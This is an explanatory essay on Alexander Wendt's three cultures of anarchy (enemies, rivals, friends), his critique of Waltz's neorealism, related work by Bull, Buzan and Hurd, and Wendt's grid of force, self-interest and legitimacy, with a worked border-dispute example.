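# Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian cultures of anarchy

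## Anarchy and the claim that shared ideas give it its character

Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian cultures of anarchy are three forms that relations among states can take when there is no government above them. The political scientist Alexander Wendt (1999) distinguished them in *Social Theory of International Politics* by whether states regard one another as enemies (Hobbesian), rivals (Lockean) or friends (Kantian). His book is a leading statement of constructivism, the view that shared ideas largely determine how actors relate, and shape who they are and what they want. Wendt wrote it against an influential theory that states without a common government have to compete for power, whatever they think of each other.

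### Waltz's route from anarchy to self-help

Anarchy in this literature means the absence of a common government over the actors, not disorder. The United States and Canada live under anarchy, and so did the United States and the Soviet Union. In practice, the absence of central authority is a matter of degree, since great powers order small ones about and states accept many international norms as binding. Wendt mentions both complications but sets them aside because the basic problem remains of how order can arise among actors when nobody has the job of enforcing it.

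Alexander Wendt was answering structural realism, or neorealism, which Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier realists had mostly blamed power politics on human nature, but Waltz blamed the situation states are in. He defined the structure of a political system by its ordering principle, the way functions differ among its units, and the distribution of capabilities. Among states the ordering principle is always anarchy, and every state does roughly the same job, so only the distribution of capabilities can vary. In practice, this means how strong each state is and whether two great powers or several dominate.

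Waltz concluded from this that international politics is a self-help system, in which each actor can rely only on itself for its security. A state under attack has no police to call, so it has to arm or find allies. Its neighbours have to respond in kind, and states that fail to do these things lose out to those that do. Very different countries therefore end up behaving alike. Waltz did not think technology changed this. In a later restatement, he ranked nuclear weapons as the greatest change of modern history at the level of individual states, but held that international politics was still a self-help system.

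### The reply of 1992

In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) agreed with Waltz that the states of the day lived in a competitive, self-help world, but denied that anarchy was the cause. He argued that self-help follows from anarchy neither logically nor causally. These two claims need separate treatment because they are not equally strong.

The logical part of the argument is that Waltz's definition predicts little. Knowing two states' capabilities, and that no government stands over them, isn't enough to work out whether they are friends or foes, whether they recognise each other's sovereignty, or whether one of them wants to overturn the existing order. American military power means something different to Canada than it does to Cuba, although the two countries are in similar structural positions. Deriving self-help from anarchy requires a further premise about what states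 want and how they see each other. Waltz supplied one by assuming that states are self-regarding and seek security, but that assumption doesn't follow from the lack of a government.

Wendt developed this argument with a thought experiment about states that have never met. Each would have an apparatus of government and a desire to survive, but nothing that it could have learned only by dealing with others. Its desire to survive would not yet be selfish, because a state with no experience of others has no view on whether their safety threatens its own or supports it.

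The causal half of the argument is harder to establish, because self-help might not be part of the definition of anarchy and still be what anarchy reliably produces. Wendt relied on a distinction between permissive and efficient causes. An unlocked door, for example, permits a burglary but gives no one a motive to commit it. Waltz had used the same distinction in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), where anarchy lets wars happen because nothing prevents them, while the impulse to fight comes from human nature or from the domestic politics of particular states. On Wendt's reading, Waltz then slid from saying that war is always possible under anarchy to saying that it may break out at any moment, and by 1979 he was treating anarchy as if it were a sufficient cause. Wendt argues instead that states learn power politics from how they treat each other.

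Wendt conceded that neorealists may be right to treat selfish interests as fixed, since conditions at first contact might be so harsh that only self-regarding states survive. The causal claim therefore depends on how states actually tend to interact, which the thought experiment cannot settle.

Wendt treated self-help as an institution rather than a consequence of anarchy. By an institution he meant a fairly stable set of identities and interests that exists only as long as actors hold certain expectations of each other. He placed self-help within a range of possible security systems. In a competitive system, each state counts another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states are indifferent to each other's security and mostly care how well they do in absolute terms. In a cooperative system, each state treats the security of all as its own responsibility. All three lack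 a government, but only the first two are forms of self-help. Wendt concluded that Waltz's definition of structure left out the identities and interests that prevail in the system.

Some critics doubt that any of this undermines Waltz. Fiammenghi, in *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense*, argues that Wendt took his picture of Waltz from another critic, Richard Ashley. In that picture, Waltz derives competition from anarchy only by tacitly assuming that states are bad and want to compete, so competition would stop if they had peaceful identities. A realist can agree that peaceful states, all sure of each other's peacefulness, would not need power politics, but doubts that a state could ever safely assume it lived among them. This seems a fair criticism of the slogan. It is weaker against the logical point, because a doubt about other states' intentions is an attitude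 toward them, and Waltz's definition of structure does not include attitudes.

### An empty vessel

Wendt's 1999 book keeps the earlier conclusion but reworks the argument for it. Everyone agrees that particular relationships vary under anarchy; Washington's dealings with Moscow changed a good deal when the Soviet Union fell. The dispute is over whether anarchy pushes relationships across the whole system toward one pattern. Waltz thought it does. Liberal theorists trace what states want to their domestic societies, which leaves the international system with no character of its own. Wendt defends a third position, that the system does shape its members but systems differ in kind. He calls anarchy itself "an empty vessel" that acquires a logic only from what states put inside it.

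Waltz defined structure by the distribution of capabilities, but Wendt puts a distribution of ideas at its centre and gives capabilities a secondary place. He follows the sociologist Max Weber in calling a structure social when actors take each other into account in deciding what to do. To do that, they need some notion of who they are and who the other is. Some of these notions are held privately by a single government, and Wendt calls the shared ones culture. A culture of anarchy, then, is the shared knowledge about violence that prevails among actors with no government over them. This knowledge need not be true, since a false belief counts if everybody holds it and acts on it. States with very little in common domestically can still live in the same international culture.

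Wendt qualifies the scheme. He takes the existence of states as given, much as a sociologist takes people as given. He treats the three cultures as ideal types, does not claim that they are the only possible ones, and accepts that a region may have a different culture from the system around it.

In the 1992 article, self-help covered both the competitive and the individualistic system, but in the 1999 book Wendt reserves it for the Hobbesian culture. The book is also much less optimistic about change than the article's title, which suggests that states could remake their world by deciding to. The Economist's review of the book, excerpted on Cambridge University Press's page for it, still took Wendt to mean that we can change whatever our ideas have produced if we want to strongly enough. In the book, however, actors whose interests a culture has shaped acquire a stake in keeping it, so social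 construction can hinder change as well as make it possible. In the chapter on the three cultures, Wendt says explicitly that he is not arguing there that anarchy is what states make of it. He aims to show only that anarchies vary, and leaves the question of how states could move from one kind to another to the next chapter.

### War as a cultural form

Wendt distinguishes two problems that are both called the problem of order. One is getting people to work together for mutual benefit, which is what political theorists since Hobbes have usually had in mind. The other is creating stable patterns of behaviour of any kind, so that people can predict what others will do. Shared ideas can solve the second problem without solving the first. Much of the scholarship has instead equated shared ideas with things like treaties, trust and the United Nations, which Wendt regards as a mistake with large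 consequences.

Shared ideas do not necessarily make states peaceful. Two states may each believe that the other will attack as soon as it can win, and each may know that the other believes this. They then share a great deal of knowledge and can predict each other's moves rather well, yet they may fight constantly. States can share a norm that war is glorious as easily as one that it is heinous. The shared understandings about violence that Wendt has in mind range from the very general, such as "kill or be killed", to the specific, such as the use of a white flag to surrender. States that shared no ideas would not necessarily be at war with everyone either, since a lack of common beliefs does not by itself give any state a reason to attack.

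The amount of war in a century does not show whether material forces or ideas drive world politics. Wendt's claim about shared ideas is therefore neither refuted by the many wars in history nor confirmed by the fact that some regions have stopped having them. Testing it requires finding out why the states in question fought or refrained, which is much harder than counting wars. A critic might fairly object that a theory compatible with any amount of war is difficult to disprove.

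Wendt's best-known illustration is that five hundred British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones. To explain the difference, he adapts a pair of terms from Marxism, which distinguishes the forces of production (tools and machines) from the relations of production (who owns them and who works for whom). The weapons are forces of destruction. The relations of destruction are the shared understandings between states, friendly or hostile, that explain why the United States fears some weapons more than others. Wendt had used British and Soviet missiles for the same purpose in 1992, but that comparison was weaker because a realist could explain American fears by the much larger size of the Soviet arsenal. That explanation fails for North Korea, whose arsenal is the smaller one in the comparison.

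The example shows that capabilities alone are not enough to rank threats. Some realists had already moved in this direction. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats, and that raw power is only one ingredient of a threat. But the example does not show that ideas would prevail whenever they conflicted with overwhelming force, and five warheads worry people only because they would work. Wendt accepts that material conditions are sometimes decisive. He expects ideas to matter more in most cases and presents this as an empirical expectation, which the example illustrates but does not prove.

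### Bull's objection and the three labels

Many scholars supposed that shared ideas need a government behind them. Hedley Bull, who wrote *The Anarchical Society* (1977), traced this habit to what he called the domestic analogy. *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986) quotes his definition, in which the argument starts from the premise that individuals need to stand in awe of a common power to live in peace, and infers that states do too. Taken at face value, this is an argument for world government. Realists tend to keep the premise but conclude that, since no such government exists, any rules states agree on will last only as long as the balance of power behind them.

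Bull rejected the premise because states with no ruler above them still respect each other's property, keep promises and put some limits on violence. Anarchy can therefore contain a society, with common interests and rules, as well as what he called a mere system, whose parts interact but share nothing more.

Wendt says that his argument builds directly on Bull's, but he disagrees with Bull on one point. For Bull, the line between system and society is also the line between having no shared ideas and having some. The warlike anarchy is a state of nature, and common understandings arrive along with cooperation. Wendt thinks that Bull has kept an assumption of the realists he was criticising, and that it concedes too much because it leaves the violent part of history to explanations from material power. Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little had proposed roughly this division, with a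 "societal" sector for the study of ideas and the more conflictual sectors, including the strategic one, for materialists. Wendt rejects it because enmity can be as much a shared idea as friendship, and material pressure can push states into cooperating.

Wendt adapted the names of the three cultures from Martin Wight, who, like Bull, belonged to the English School, a group of scholars who study states as members of a society. Wight sorted theories of international politics into Machiavellian, Grotian and Kantian traditions. Wendt replaced Machiavelli with Hobbes and Grotius with Locke, and applied the scheme to actual systems of states. He uses the names as metaphors and does not claim to follow the philosophers closely, so a reader cannot learn what a Lockean culture is from Locke's *Two Treatises*.

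The disclaimer is especially useful for Hobbes. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* repeats the standard objection to the textbook reading of Hobbes, which is that his argument about individuals in a state of nature does not carry over to sovereign states. One reason is that Hobbes thought individuals roughly equal, since even a strong person is vulnerable to a weaker one, and it is hard to say anything similar of Luxembourg and the United States. If the specialists are right, Hobbes's own reasoning gives little support for expecting a war of all against all among states. This does not weaken Wendt's argument, because his Hobbesian culture depends on what states believe about each other and would be just as Hobbesian, in his sense, among very unequal states.

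## Enemies, rivals and friends: the three roles and the systems they produce

Each of the three cultures has a single role at its core. A role, in Wendt's sense, is a position that a shared culture offers an actor, and it belongs to the structure rather than to whoever occupies it. The American presidency, for example, outlasts each president and that president's beliefs and ambitions. Britain acted as "balancer" among the European great powers in the nineteenth century, but the position came from the arrangement those powers had with one another. Wendt distinguishes a role from a role-identity, which is what a government believes about its own part in the world. Many students of foreign policy had used the word "role" for that belief.

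Wendt defines each role by what a state believes about the other side's violence, and derives the state's behaviour from that belief. A Hobbesian culture requires more than two states that see each other as enemies. As more members of a system come to see each other this way, he expects them to pass a tipping point, after which governments regard enmity as a feature of the system and assume it even of states they know little about. They then predict each other's behaviour more from the role than from what they know of each other. The tendencies he ascribes to each culture are meant to describe systems past that point, and appear only where nothing blocks them.

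### Enmity

A state sees another actor as an enemy when it believes that the actor denies its right to exist as a free agent and so will not voluntarily limit its violence. Wendt drew on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who put the distinction between friend and enemy at the centre of politics. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage. Britain and Argentina were not enemies in this sense during the Falklands War of 1982, because they were fighting over islands and neither thought the other meant to abolish it.

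Wendt distinguishes enemies from rivals by the kind of revisionism, or wish to overturn the status quo, that states attribute to them. States attribute deep revisionism to enemies, which means they believe an enemy threatens their life or liberty. They attribute shallow revisionism to rivals, whose aims are limited to changing their behaviour or taking their property, such as a policy, a province or a trading right. An enemy stops only when it runs out of strength or when a balance of power or a higher authority stops it, whereas a rival also restrains itself.

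Wendt's concept of enmity covers both real and imagined threats. It applies to Jews in Nazi Germany, who were right to see the Nazis as a threat to their existence, and to the Nazis, whose belief that Jews threatened Germany was a delusion.

A state that faces an enemy tends to act like a deep revisionist, even if it only wants to keep what it has, and tries to destroy or conquer the enemy before the enemy does the same to it. It discounts the future heavily and plans for the worst case rather than the most likely one, so it seldom reciprocates conciliatory gestures. It watches relative military power above all else, because it has already made up its mind about the enemy's intentions and can only use the enemy's strength to predict when an attack will come. It may strike first if war looks certain, especially when weapons favour the attacker. Once war breaks out, it fights without limits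 because limits would put it at a disadvantage.

Realists would accept most of this description, but Wendt disagrees with them about the explanation. He prefers to call the behaviour itself "realpolitik" and to reserve "realism" for a theory that traces it to material forces. He traces it instead to how governments regard one another.

Enmity also tends to confirm itself. When one state arms, ignores friendly gestures and prepares to strike first, the other concludes that its suspicions were correct. It responds in the same way, which confirms the first state's suspicions. Wendt does not claim that all hostility begins as a misunderstanding. If two states want to conquer each other, realpolitik is as much a result of their conflict as a cause. Once the cycle is running, though, what either side originally wanted matters less, because their conduct has made each a real danger to the other.

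A system in which the role of enemy prevails is a war of all against all. No actor can count on others for help or even basic self-restraint (self-help in Wendt's narrower sense of 1999), and whatever makes one state safer makes another less safe. War is endemic, though costs or exhaustion may suppress it for years. Political units that are bad at war die out. Wendt agrees with Waltz that the survivors will come to resemble one another as fighting organisations, but he also predicts, as Waltz does not, that weak states will disappear at a high rate. Strong states absorb them, so the number of units falls and power gathers in empires. States too strong to conquer do balance against each other, but each would end the balance by conquest if it could, so Wendt expects concentration to prevail over balancing in the long run. He also expects very few states to stay neutral. The exceptions are states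 protected by geography, like Switzerland in the Second World War, and new weapons can remove that protection.

States in a Hobbesian culture also share practical knowledge of how to deal with enemies, such as how to make war, convey a threat or arrange a surrender. Wendt contrasts this with first encounters, such as the Mongols' arrival in medieval Europe or the Spanish conquest of the Americas. In such encounters, each side formed its ideas about the other at home and the two sides do not share them, so there is Hobbesian violence without a Hobbesian culture. He argues that anarchy merely permitted these conquests, and that things would have gone very differently if the conquistadors had brought a rule against interfering in other societies, like the one in the television series *Star Trek*. This is a fair point about causes, but it leaves open how often an actor with such an overwhelming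 advantage would adopt such a rule.

### Rivalry

A state sees another as a rival when it believes the other accepts its right to exist but is willing to use force in disputes. Rivals expect each other to act as if they recognised each other's sovereignty. Because sovereignty covers territory, this gives each state a claim to enough territory to live on, but not necessarily to any particular piece of it. Two rivals can therefore fight over where their border runs without either questioning the other's right to exist.

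Wendt distinguishes having sovereignty from having a right to it. A state that controls its territory is sovereign in fact, without anyone's permission. It has a right to sovereignty only once other states accept its independence and so limit what they do. A powerful state might manage without this right, but the right lets a weak state keep a sovereignty it could never defend. Wendt links this restraint to the sociologist Norbert Elias, who held that self-restraint is the essence of civilisation.

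In a rivalry, a state can return the other side's restraint or exploit it, a choice it does not have under enmity. Wendt suggests that Hitler may have exploited such restraint after the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. In such cases, one side sees a rival while the other behaves as an enemy, and Wendt expects both sides to become enemies quickly. He thinks this seldom happens in the modern world because most states return restraint.

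States that treat each other as rivals respect each other's sovereignty, however bitter the dispute. Because a state no longer has to plan for its own destruction, it can look further ahead, weigh outcomes by how probable they are, and accept a bargain from which the other side gains more. It still cares about relative military power, because others may use force, but this no longer dominates every decision, and it can rely on allies more safely when its own strength falls short. If a dispute leads to war, rivals limit their violence. Wendt cites just war theory, the body of thought about when and how states may fight, as one expression of these limits.

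War is both accepted and constrained in a system of rivals. Wendt allows that it could be as frequent as in a Hobbesian system and could kill a great many people, but it rarely eliminates states. He borrows a distinction from the political scientist John Ruggie between constitutive wars, which settle which units will exist, and configurative wars, in which units that accept each other's existence fight over territory and strategic advantage. The usual statistical definition of a war, a conflict with at least a thousand battle deaths, covers both. Wendt thinks grouping them is a mistake because they probably have different causes and end in different ways.

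Membership in a Lockean system is fairly stable, and very weak states can survive because stronger ones let them. When a state attempts a conquest, others tend to join forces to reverse it, as a coalition did after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. This protection extends only to recognised members, so it did not cover the indigenous states of the Americas, whose sovereignty Europeans did not acknowledge. States that have no quarrel with anyone can also stay out of other states' wars, since belligerents now respect neutrality.

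Less intuitively, Wendt argues that balancing power works better when survival does not depend on it. If falling behind could be fatal, every state tries to get ahead, and eventually one succeeds. When states recognise each other's sovereignty, they risk losing only some influence or a strip of land, so they can accept a modest loss of position and the balance has a chance to settle. Recognition thus halts the Hobbesian drift toward empire. Most states then do not need the balance to survive, although it insures them in case recognition fails.

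### Why Wendt says that Waltz described a Lockean system

Wendt uses his analysis of rivalry to argue against Waltz, and he goes further than he did in his 1992 article. He claims that the anarchy in *Theory of International Politics*, which readers usually take to be Hobbesian, is really Lockean. Waltz compares states to firms in a market, but firms compete within institutions that stop them from killing one another. Waltz also makes balancing the central tendency of anarchy, observes that modern states seldom die, and assumes that they want security more than power. Wendt associates all of this with a culture in which states already recognise each other's sovereignty. He concludes that neorealism can be true only in a Lockean culture, and that neorealists benefit from realism's reputation for toughness even though they describe a much gentler world.

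The assumption about motives is weak evidence because a preference for security does not distinguish the two cultures. Wendt says that states in a Hobbesian culture may want only security and still have to act as though they wanted power. The death rate is much stronger evidence. If weak states die out in a Hobbesian system but not in the world Waltz describes, then Waltz's world is not Hobbesian by Wendt's definition.

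But a low death rate shows only that states are not conquering each other, not why. They might refrain because they expect to lose more than they would gain, even if they care nothing for each other's rights. Wendt accepts that force upholds Lockean norms in some cases but doubts that it could explain their long survival. Even if he is wrong, he has shown that Waltz was theorising about only one kind of anarchy, which is not the harshest kind.

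Wendt also rightly questions the word "self-help". Many small states became sovereign because great powers chose not to stop them, which he calls a passive form of "other-help". These states do not rely on themselves alone, because they owe their independence partly to other states' restraint.

### Friendship

Friends expect each other to settle disputes without war or the threat of war, and to fight on the same side if a third party threatens one of them. They expect this to continue indefinitely. Wendt calls these expectations the rule of non-violence and the rule of mutual aid. He named the culture after Immanuel Kant, who expressed hope for a lasting peace among republics in his essay *Perpetual Peace*. Wendt thinks republics may be sufficient for this culture, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

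Wendt insists on both rules because neither implies the other. Two states may never fight and yet be indifferent to each other's fate. States can also aid each other against outsiders while using violence between themselves, which Wendt compares to a husband who beats his wife but protects her from other men. Either rule alone, he wrote in 1999, gives a pattern not much different from rivalry, but together they support each other. Peace with a neighbour gives a state little security if an outsider can overrun both countries, and states that settle their own quarrels by force will not keep defending one another for long.

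Friendship in this sense is about national security and need not extend to other issues. The United States and Canada argue over fishing, trade and the environment, and the rules only prevent them from settling those disputes by war or the threat of war. The definition also does not require warm feelings. States may follow both rules purely out of self-interest, and Wendt concedes that most people would hardly call this friendship.

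Friends and allies do many of the same things, but they expect different things to happen afterwards. Allies cooperate against a particular threat, assume that they will eventually return to a condition in which they might fight each other, and plan accordingly. Friends can fall out too, but they do not plan on it. Joint action is therefore poor evidence of friendship, since allies may fight together for years. How partners prepare for the time after the threat has passed is better evidence. In 1999 Wendt thought that NATO had perhaps begun as an alliance and had since become something its members expected to be permanent. He acknowledged a rival explanation, that the Soviet threat had merely suppressed the old rivalries within the West.

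The rule of non-violence produces what political scientists call a security community. Adler and Barnett, in *Security Communities*, credit Richard Van Wagenen with proposing the idea in the early 1950s and Karl Deutsch and his associates with the first full study, published in 1957. Deutsch defined a security community as a group of people so integrated that there is "real assurance" that they will settle their disputes without fighting. He distinguished amalgamated security communities, in which formerly independent units merge under a common government, from pluralistic ones, in which the members keep their legal independence. His example of an amalgamated community was the United States. Only the pluralistic kind is a form of anarchy, and it is the kind Wendt means.

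Wendt answers the objection that nobody can guarantee peace among independent states by pointing out that governments cannot guarantee it among their own citizens either, as civil wars show. He adds that Deutsch and his colleagues found pluralistic communities to have the better record of keeping the peace. The members of such a community keep their weapons and remain able to attack, but they no longer regard war as a legitimate way to settle disputes among themselves, even when the stronger party could win easily.

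Mutual aid gives rise to collective security, in which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They commit themselves in advance, without knowing who the attacker will be or whether their own safety will be at stake. A member that helps another does not expect that same member to repay it soon, but trusts that others will help when it needs them. Scholars have traditionally defined collective security as worldwide and counted anything smaller as balance-of-power politics. Wendt finds this too strict, since the members of a region or bloc may protect one another in this way while remaining rivals of everybody outside. Another constructivist, Frederking (2003), argued in *Constructing Post-Cold War Collective Security* that the dominant trend in global security since the Cold War was the gradual construction of collective security rules. He thought the attacks of September 11 had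 sharpened existing tensions over how to implement those rules but had not fundamentally changed world politics.

A Kantian system is still an anarchy, but its rules have considerable authority if most states accept them as binding and enforce them together. Wendt therefore proposes measuring how centralised power is separately from how much authority the system's norms have, two things scholars have usually conflated. A well-functioning state scores high on both. A mature Kantian culture would have authoritative norms without any central power, and Wendt thought scholars were only beginning to work out how to describe this.

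### One border dispute in three cultures

| | Hobbesian culture (enemies) | Lockean culture (rivals) | Kantian culture (friends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state believes about the other | It denies my right to exist | It accepts my right to exist but may use force | It will not use force and will help me against outsiders |
| What it thinks the other may fight for | My life or liberty | My behaviour or property | Nothing, in disputes with me |
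| How it plans | For the worst case, over a short horizon | For likely outcomes, over a longer horizon | For a relationship with no end date |
| War within the system | Endemic, with no built-in limits | Accepted, but limited | No longer a legitimate way to settle disputes |
| Fate of weak states | The strong absorb them | They survive if others recognise them | They can also count on help |
| Balance of power | Precarious; power concentrates | Fairly stable | Collective security takes its place |
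| Neutrality | Rarely possible | A respected status | At odds with mutual aid |

Suppose two neighbouring states claim the same river valley. The northern state has ten army divisions, the southern state has six, and a third state to the east has eight. Only the culture of anarchy changes, while the valley and the number of divisions stay the same.

If the states are enemies, the southern government will take the northern claim as the first step in a conquest. It cares about the valley chiefly because losing the river crossing might make a bad military position hopeless in the next battle. It therefore cannot sell the valley at any price, nor agree to a division that would leave the north stronger, and it calls up its reserves. The northern government, which holds the same beliefs about the south, sees preparations for an attack and has strong reason to attack before the reserves arrive.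 If it wins, it will not stop at the valley, because that would leave a weakened enemy on its border. The eastern state cannot stay out of the war either. If the north conquered the south, it would be far stronger than the eastern state, which therefore has to help the south or seize a share for itself.

Among rivals, the southern government expects to lose at most the valley, not its capital. The ratio of ten to six still matters because both sides know the north could take the valley by force. The south may offer water rights or half the land, or it may fight in the hope that the north won't think the valley is worth a long war. Thousands of soldiers could die, but both states will still exist after the war, with a new border between them. The eastern state can declare itself neutral and expect both armies to stay off its territory. If the northern army marched on toward the southern capital,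 it would alarm every state that relies on the same right to exist, and some of them would probably try to push it back.

If the two are friends, they take the case to arbitration without the north mentioning its ten divisions or the south worrying about them. The north may still have an advantage, since Wendt expects economic, institutional and rhetorical power to count for more among friends, and the north may well have more of these too. The south could lose the valley, but if the eastern state attacked the south the following year, northern troops would come to its aid. To the southern government, the same ten divisions are a mortal danger if the north is an enemy, an influence on the outcome of the dispute if it is a rival, and extra protection if it is a friend.

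The example takes the beliefs as given, so it shows how much they would matter if states held them, but not whether the south could still see the north as a friend if the north had a hundred divisions instead of ten. It also suggests that the scheme can be hard to apply, because an observer who saw only the first month of fighting in the valley could not tell whether the two states were enemies or rivals. The best evidence would come later, from what the winner did with its victory or from records of what the loser had feared.

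### How many cultures are there?

Wendt had never called his list complete, and he revised it a few years later. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) lists four cultures of anarchy on the way to a single world state. It keeps the Hobbesian and Lockean cultures but divides the Kantian culture of friendship into two. In world society, states settle their disputes peacefully but owe each other no help. The culture of collective security adds a duty to help each other.

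This is a real change from 1999, when he saw non-violence without mutual aid as much like rivalry. He separated them partly because limited war lets states survive but still kills people. When states give up war altogether, they begin to recognize individuals in other countries as well as those countries' governments.

Wendt does not expect a world society to last in that form, and illustrates why with three states. A and B live in peace, and C threatens B alone. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile power on a border that used to be safe. So A has an interest in defending B even though C has no quarrel with A, and by the same reasoning B has an interest in defending A. This explains why peaceful neighbours might adopt mutual aid. The argument is less persuasive when there are many neighbours, since each can hope that another will do the fighting.

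The two rules can also combine in a way that neither list includes, where states defend each other against outsiders but use force among themselves. The Warsaw Pact came close to this. Its members had promised to defend one another, but in 1968 the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, another member. This resembles Wendt's example of the violent husband, and in both cases one party is much stronger than the other.

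Buzan (2004), in *The primary institutions of international society*, takes an English School approach and places international societies along a spectrum rather than in three cultures. At the pluralist end, states share little more than rules for coexistence, and toward the solidarist end they share values and common projects. He expects a society's place on the spectrum to be closely related to its primary institutions, which are durable practices, such as sovereignty and diplomacy, that evolved more than they were designed. These practices determine who counts as an actor and which actions are legitimate. A spectrum has no natural number of divisions, so scholars can divide it into as many types as they find useful.

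Wendt and Buzan are partly answering different questions. Wendt sorts systems by the violence states expect from one another, so two Lockean systems count as the same type even if one has open trade and many shared institutions while the other has only embassies and a truce. This simplification is sensible for studying whether weak states will survive, but it would be a poor guide to how states run a monetary system. The exact number of types therefore seems minor. A more serious problem would arise if some arrangements did not fit anywhere on a line from enemies to friends.

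### Unequal roles

Wendt's three roles are all symmetric, in that both parties hold the same one, whereas most social roles come in complementary pairs, such as teacher and student, patron and client, or master and slave. He explains the symmetry of enmity by arguing that a state facing an enemy has to become one to survive. For the scheme as a whole, he says only that anarchy makes it hard to sustain unequal roles until the problem of violence has eased. He refers here to Waltz, who reasoned that specialisation makes each party depend on the other. If no government will enforce the bargain, a state that leaves its defence to another risks its survival. Each state therefore performs all the basic tasks for itself, and states end up alike.

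This reasoning explains why states would decline an unequal role if they had a choice, but it works much less well for roles that one party forces on the other. A master does not need the slave's consent to a division of labour, and the absence of any higher authority leaves him free to impose it. The weaker side may want to answer hostility with hostility but lack the means. The symmetry of enmity therefore depends on both sides being able to do each other serious harm, a condition missing from the definition of the role. The clause also implies that unequal roles should become easier to sustain once Lockean or Kantian norms have brought violence under control, yet Wendt still gives those cultures only one role each.

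The theory includes domination as an aim, since an enemy may want to enslave as well as to kill, but it does not cover what happens to the victims once an actor achieves that aim. Wendt says that when one state conquers another, the two become a single unit. For a theory of anarchy, the conquest therefore reduces the number of states, and what the rulers do with the conquered is a domestic matter.

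Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, found Wendt's hypotheses about how states develop a shared identity plausible, but was troubled that they took so little account of inequality of power and cultural diversity. Some historical forms of order would be hard to classify without considering inequality of power. Buzan cites research on East Asia that identifies the tribute system as an institution of the international society centred on China. Smaller courts acknowledged the Chinese emperor's superiority, sent tribute missions, and had a place in the order on terms that the emperor largely set. This relationship was neither enmity, since the emperor generally let them exist, nor rivalry in Wendt's sense, since the parties did not recognise each other as equals.

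The 2003 article partly fills the gap. Wendt argues there that people and states want recognition, meaning that others accept them as independent subjects with a legitimate standing. A slave has none, while a peasant in France before the Revolution had some, though less than a noble. Following the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, Wendt holds that all such unequal arrangements are unstable in the long run, for two reasons. First, people who lack recognition will struggle for it, and holding them down takes resources. Second, the master is dissatisfied too, because he values recognition only from someone whose judgement he respects, and he does not respect the slave's.

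Wendt admits that unequal orders have nonetheless lasted for a very long time. People often put their physical safety before recognition. Some learn to believe they deserve no better, and those who want to rebel have trouble organising. He claims only that the desire for recognition eventually wears such orders down.

Hegel's point about the master is the less convincing of the two reasons. It assumes that the master wants recognition from the slave, but slaveholders could get all the esteem they wanted from one another. The other reason, that suppression takes a lot of resources, is stronger, but it holds only while that remains true.

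## Force, self-interest or legitimacy: why actors keep to a culture

Wendt's three roles describe what states expect of one another, but they do not explain why a state meets those expectations. A government might leave a neighbour's territory alone because a stronger army would stop it, because it gains more from peace than from conquest, or because it thinks the territory rightfully belongs to the neighbour. Wendt treats these reasons as three degrees of internalisation, which is how deeply an actor has taken in a norm.

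At the first degree, a state obeys because others force it to, or because it faces certain and immediate punishment. It knows the rule but does not accept it, and will break it once the pressure ends. At the second degree, a state has a real choice and obeys because doing so gets it something else it wants, such as security or trade. At the third, it thinks the norm is legitimate. It has made other states' expectations part of how it sees itself, and it obeys because it wants to. Wendt thinks force and self-interest affect what states do and what they believe about their surroundings, but only legitimacy changes who they are and what they want.

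The line between force and self-interest is blurry, because any threat can be described as a cost. Wendt admits this, but points out that courts still draw the line when they excuse someone who committed a crime under duress. Ian Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, uses the same three categories. He suggests that coercion leaves an actor worse off than before, whereas self-interested compliance leaves it better off than any alternative would. These definitions can overlap, since a man who hands his wallet to a mugger is worse off than he was but better off than if he had refused. Hurd also suggests, more usefully, that a self-interested actor restrains itself, while a coerced actor is restrained by others.

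Separating self-interest from legitimacy requires a distinction between interest and self-interest. A citizen who wants to obey the law acts on an interest, but not on self-interest, because the citizen is not using the law as a tool. If "self-interest" covered this citizen too, no conduct could count against a self-interest explanation. Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule, so even a bad rule can be legitimate in this sense.

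### Nine combinations

Any of the three cultures can rest on any of the three motives, so Wendt arranges them in a grid of nine cells.

| | Hobbesian (enemies) | Lockean (rivals) | Kantian (friends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (third degree) | States value having an enemy | Conquest does not come up as an option | States count each other's security as their own |
| Self-interest (second degree) | States choose ruthless policies because they expect them to pay | Respecting sovereignty pays better than conquest | Friendship is a strategy that states keep up while it pays |
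| Force (first degree) | Hostile surroundings compel states to fight | Stronger states or strong defences stop would-be conquerors | The danger of war stops would-be attackers |

Wendt's grid of three cultures and three reasons for keeping to them (force, self-interest and legitimacy) has nine cells. He thinks scholars tend to consider only the diagonal from enmity under compulsion to friendship out of conviction, because they equate shared ideas with cooperation. He treats all nine combinations as possible and leaves it to research to find out which one a given system fits. Different states may also keep to the same culture for different reasons.

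Force can make enemies even of states that want only security, if each wrongly assumes that the others mean to conquer it. Material force compels each state, but a shared belief leads them to use it. Wendt thinks that force also compels the states in a group of would-be conquerors, because each wants its neighbours to surrender without a war but has to fight when they resist. He cites the wars of Napoleon and Hitler as cases in which an upheaval at home led one powerful state to reject Lockean norms, forcing the others to fight by Hobbesian rules for a time.

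Even when states keep to a Lockean culture out of self-interest, they depend on shared ideas, because they can avoid provoking each other only if they agree on what counts as a provocation. Wendt takes an example from the political scientist Barry Weingast. Before the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, European rulers might have applauded a prince for forcing another state to become Catholic. Afterwards, the same act violated the other ruler's right to choose his subjects' religion.

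### A peace kept by force

Wendt thinks that fear could produce half of friendship, the expectation that disputes will end without fighting, even among states with no goodwill toward each other. States that would gladly attack each other may never do so because war would harm them too much. He suggests that nuclear weapons, economic interdependence and the fragility of modern societies could all have this effect. If every state knows that the others face the same harm, they can all expect disputes to be settled peacefully. Wendt notes that this gives a rationale for letting nuclear weapons spread in a managed way.

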